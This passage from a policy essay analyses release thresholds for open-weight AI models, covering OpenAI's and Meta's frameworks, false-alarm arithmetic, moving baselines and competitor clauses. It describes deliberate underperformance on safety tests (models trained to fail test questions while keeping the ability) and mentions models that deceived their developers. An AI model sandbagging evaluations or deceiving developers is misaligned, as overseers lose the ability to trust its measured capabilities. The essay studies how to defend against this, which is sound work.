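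This flexibility also makes the zones less useful for settling disputes, because two developers could run the same tests, judge society's defences differently and put the same model in different zones. The framework includes specific red lines for biology, hacking and other dangers from a companion document, but gives no numerical versions of them for open releases.

### OpenAI's and Meta's thresholds

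OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has more definite triggers. For gpt-oss, OpenAI applied the High biology threshold, which counts help only if novices could not have got it from the tools available in 2021. Before releasing a model that reaches High, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. At the higher Critical threshold, it would also halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards were needed. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that this framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

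The main protections against malicious users in OpenAI's framework are monitoring, limiting access to trusted people, and refusals that are hard to get around with tricks. None of these would last once the weights were public. If a model intended for open release reached the High threshold, OpenAI would probably have to keep the weights private or find a way to remove the dangerous ability.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets a numerical threshold for hacking ability. Testers start with simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, and allow the model ten attempts at each. If it succeeds on at least 75 percent of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and does not release it until harder tests are complete. The rating becomes final if, for example, the model can attack a realistic company network from start to finish without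 setting off an alarm, or can exploit a critical flaw in popular software. Meta would then release it only with safeguards that reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

GLM-5.3 might well count as high-risk by Meta's standard, given the Firefox attack that Epoch AI built with it, but Z.ai published it. Özcan and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in 2025, when Anthropic put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure the same dangers, but the example shows that one company's threshold achieves little if its competitors have none.

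Meta may soon have to apply its own threshold to an open-weight release. According to The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, the company still plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 and has not decided whether to publish those of version 1.3.

### False alarms

Even a good test produces many false alarms when dangerous models are rare. Suppose 5 percent of models are dangerous, and a test is right 90 percent of the time about dangerous and safe models alike. Out of 1,000 models:

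| | Test flags it | Test clears it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged models, about 32 percent, are dangerous, so a developer whose model was flagged could truthfully say it was probably safe.

In the earlier example, where publishing a model had a benefit of 2 and a possible harm of 100, restriction was better whenever the probability of danger exceeded 2 percent. A flagged model is far above that threshold, so the developer should restrict it, while a cleared one, at about 0.6 percent, is well below it. Publishing all 1,000 models would bring benefits of 2,000 and harm of 5,000, for a net loss of 3,000. Publishing only the 860 cleared models would bring benefits of 1,720 and harm of 500, for a net gain of 1,220. Withholding the safe models that were flagged by mistake would give up benefits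 of 190.

Because most flagged models are safe, a short hold and a second test make more sense than a permanent ban. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, a model that fails both has an 81 percent chance of being dangerous, which would justify a much longer restriction.

If a model fails the first test and passes the second, the two results cancel out and its probability of danger returns to 5 percent, which is still too high for publication in this example. A third test would settle most of these cases. About 77 of the 90 models with mixed results would pass it, and publishing those would add a net gain of about 110. A rule that let developers retest until they passed once would lose this gain.

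Meta's procedure for assessing hacking risks follows the same logic. It starts with a cheap test, then imposes a provisional hold until a better test is done. OpenAI also starts with automated tests and can follow them with laboratory studies or expert reviews. Neither procedure helps much if both stages have the same weakness, such as relying on the same written questions.

The pass mark should depend on how bad the harm could be. Suppose a stricter mark catches 98 percent of dangerous models but also flags 30 percent of safe ones. If the harm is 100, the stricter mark produces a net gain of 1,232, about the same as the original test. If the harm is 1,000, the stricter mark still produces a net gain of 332, while the original test produces a net loss of 3,280, which is much worse than publishing nothing. A threshold for pandemic risk should therefore allow many more false alarms than one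 for ordinary cybercrime.

Testing only the most capable models would also reduce false alarms. If 30 percent of those models were dangerous, about 79 percent of the flagged models would be dangerous.

### Training to the test

A trigger gives developers a reason to keep the score below the threshold. At present, some want high scores on hacking tests because these attract customers. Z.ai, for example, advertised GLM-5.3's results. If a high score could block publication, a developer might test the model with poor tools or allow it too few attempts. It could also train the model to fail the test questions while leaving the underlying ability intact.

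Meta keeps some of its safety tests away from the teams that train its models. This prevents the model from learning the questions by accident, but it is weaker protection against a company that wants a low score, because that company controls both the training and the tests. Under OpenAI's framework, if testers cannot overcome a model's deliberate underperformance, they are to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do.

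An outside evaluator with private test questions and permission to fine-tune the model would be harder to fool. Choosing an indicator close to the feared harm also helps. A developer can train a model to give wrong answers in a biology quiz without losing anything customers want, but would have difficulty making it bad at attacking software while keeping it good at repairing software.

### A rising baseline and rivals' releases

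A trigger may never fire if evaluators compare each model only with the one before. Suppose 10 percent of novices can complete a dangerous procedure with ordinary tools, each new model raises this by three percentage points, and the trigger is an increase of ten points. If the baseline moves with every release, the measured increase is always three points. If the baseline stays at 10 percent, the trigger fires at the fourth model, when 22 percent of novices succeed, an increase of 12 points.

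OpenAI avoids this problem in biology by using the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Meta judges several kinds of cyberattack against what would be feasible without advanced AI. But a fixed baseline can lead to restrictions that prevent little harm, such as withholding a model when people can already download an equivalent one that raises novices' success to 22 percent.

A trigger could use both comparisons. The fixed baseline would determine whether the trigger is met, so that officials notice the total increase in danger. The current baseline would then help them choose a response. If an equivalent model is already public, screening DNA orders is likely to achieve more than withholding the new model.

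Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared.

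The conditions make the clause narrower than the "escape clause" Karnofsky suggests for voluntary commitments, which would let a company abandon its promises if a competitor that had made none was close to overtaking it. But open models weaken one of OpenAI's conditions. A published model may have almost no effective safeguards, so nearly any protection on a hosted service would be stronger. That leaves the condition about overall risk as the main constraint, and OpenAI itself judges whether it is met.

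Companies have a good reason for such clauses, since one that keeps costly safeguards when its competitors do not may lose customers without making anyone safer. But several companies could use one another's releases as excuses to relax their safeguards. Such excuses would be harder to make if a company could relax its safeguards only after an outside evaluator had confirmed that its model and the competitor's were equivalent in the relevant ability.

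### Developers who measure themselves

OpenAI and Meta each decide whether their own models have crossed a threshold. An internal group advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the decision under the oversight of a board committee. At Meta, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign the risk level, and either can approve a release. These people know the models well, but they work for companies that benefit from releasing them.

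The wording of the triggers also leaves room for judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it specifies so little about how sure OpenAI must be. A more basic problem, according to Özcan and colleagues, is that Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the models had stayed below the framework's thresholds. In its current framework, Meta promises a report with each advanced release, which would make a similar omission easier to notice.

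Karnofsky expects voluntary promises to fail once large profits are at stake, and thinks triggers will eventually need outside auditors and legal enforcement. NTIA also wanted the government to decide which models should be tested before their weights were published, with the results made public where possible.

Even evaluators who measure a model honestly may find that someone has changed the threshold for action. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines what people might have promised in 2020, such as pausing development if an AI deceived its developers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done such things or come close, and the post argues that companies should act as if they had made those promises.

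That argument is too simple, because some thresholds that sounded alarming in 2020 may turn out to be poor signs of danger. Karnofsky himself warned in 2024 that many of the tests then in use could look ill-conceived after another year or two. But a developer that can revise a threshold after seeing a bad result is not really committed to it. One solution is to let the developer change the threshold only for models it has not yet started testing, and to require it to publish the reason.

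### Early warning from closed models

Developers cannot recall a model's weights after publication, even if new evidence meets an agreed threshold. In March 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* put downloads of OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model at more than 3 million a month. If someone discovers a dangerous ability in such a model, the agreed response has to be one that still works after release, such as repairing software, tightening controls on materials or holding back the next model.

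Closed models can give earlier notice of what open models will be able to do, because open models usually match them some months later. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway" and wanted officials to track its length. In 2024, NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* collected estimates of the interval from companies and advocacy groups. These ranged from about six months to a year and a half, though Meta replied that nobody could give a general figure.

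The time to prepare has since become short. Suppose a closed model crosses a hacking threshold and an open model matches it four months later, the lower end of AISI's estimate. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, and Google's Project Zero normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw. Together these take 112 of the roughly 120 days, leaving officials about a week to make decisions. With a seven-month lag, they would have more than three months. The work therefore has to start automatically, on deadlines set in the trigger, because a government that first debates what to do will probably not finish before the open model arrives.

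A finding about a closed model should not automatically block the release of an open one, since the two may differ in the ability that matters. For example, the open model GLM-5.3 matched the closed model Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was much worse at exploiting them. The closed model's result is a good reason to prepare defences and to require tests of any open model that comes close to it. Whether the open model can be published should then depend on its own results.

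This warning can fail if an open developer makes an unexpected leap, or if a closed company keeps its most capable model private and tells nobody what it can do. NTIA therefore recommended auditing closed models, and making the audits compulsory if the law allowed.

Closed services can also provide evidence about attackers, which tests of a model cannot. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests studying misuse of hosted models to infer how people might misuse comparable open ones. If a provider catches many serious attempts to use its model for attacks, the case for withholding an open equivalent becomes much stronger. Catching few is weaker evidence, because attackers who know the provider is watching may prefer to wait for a model they can download.
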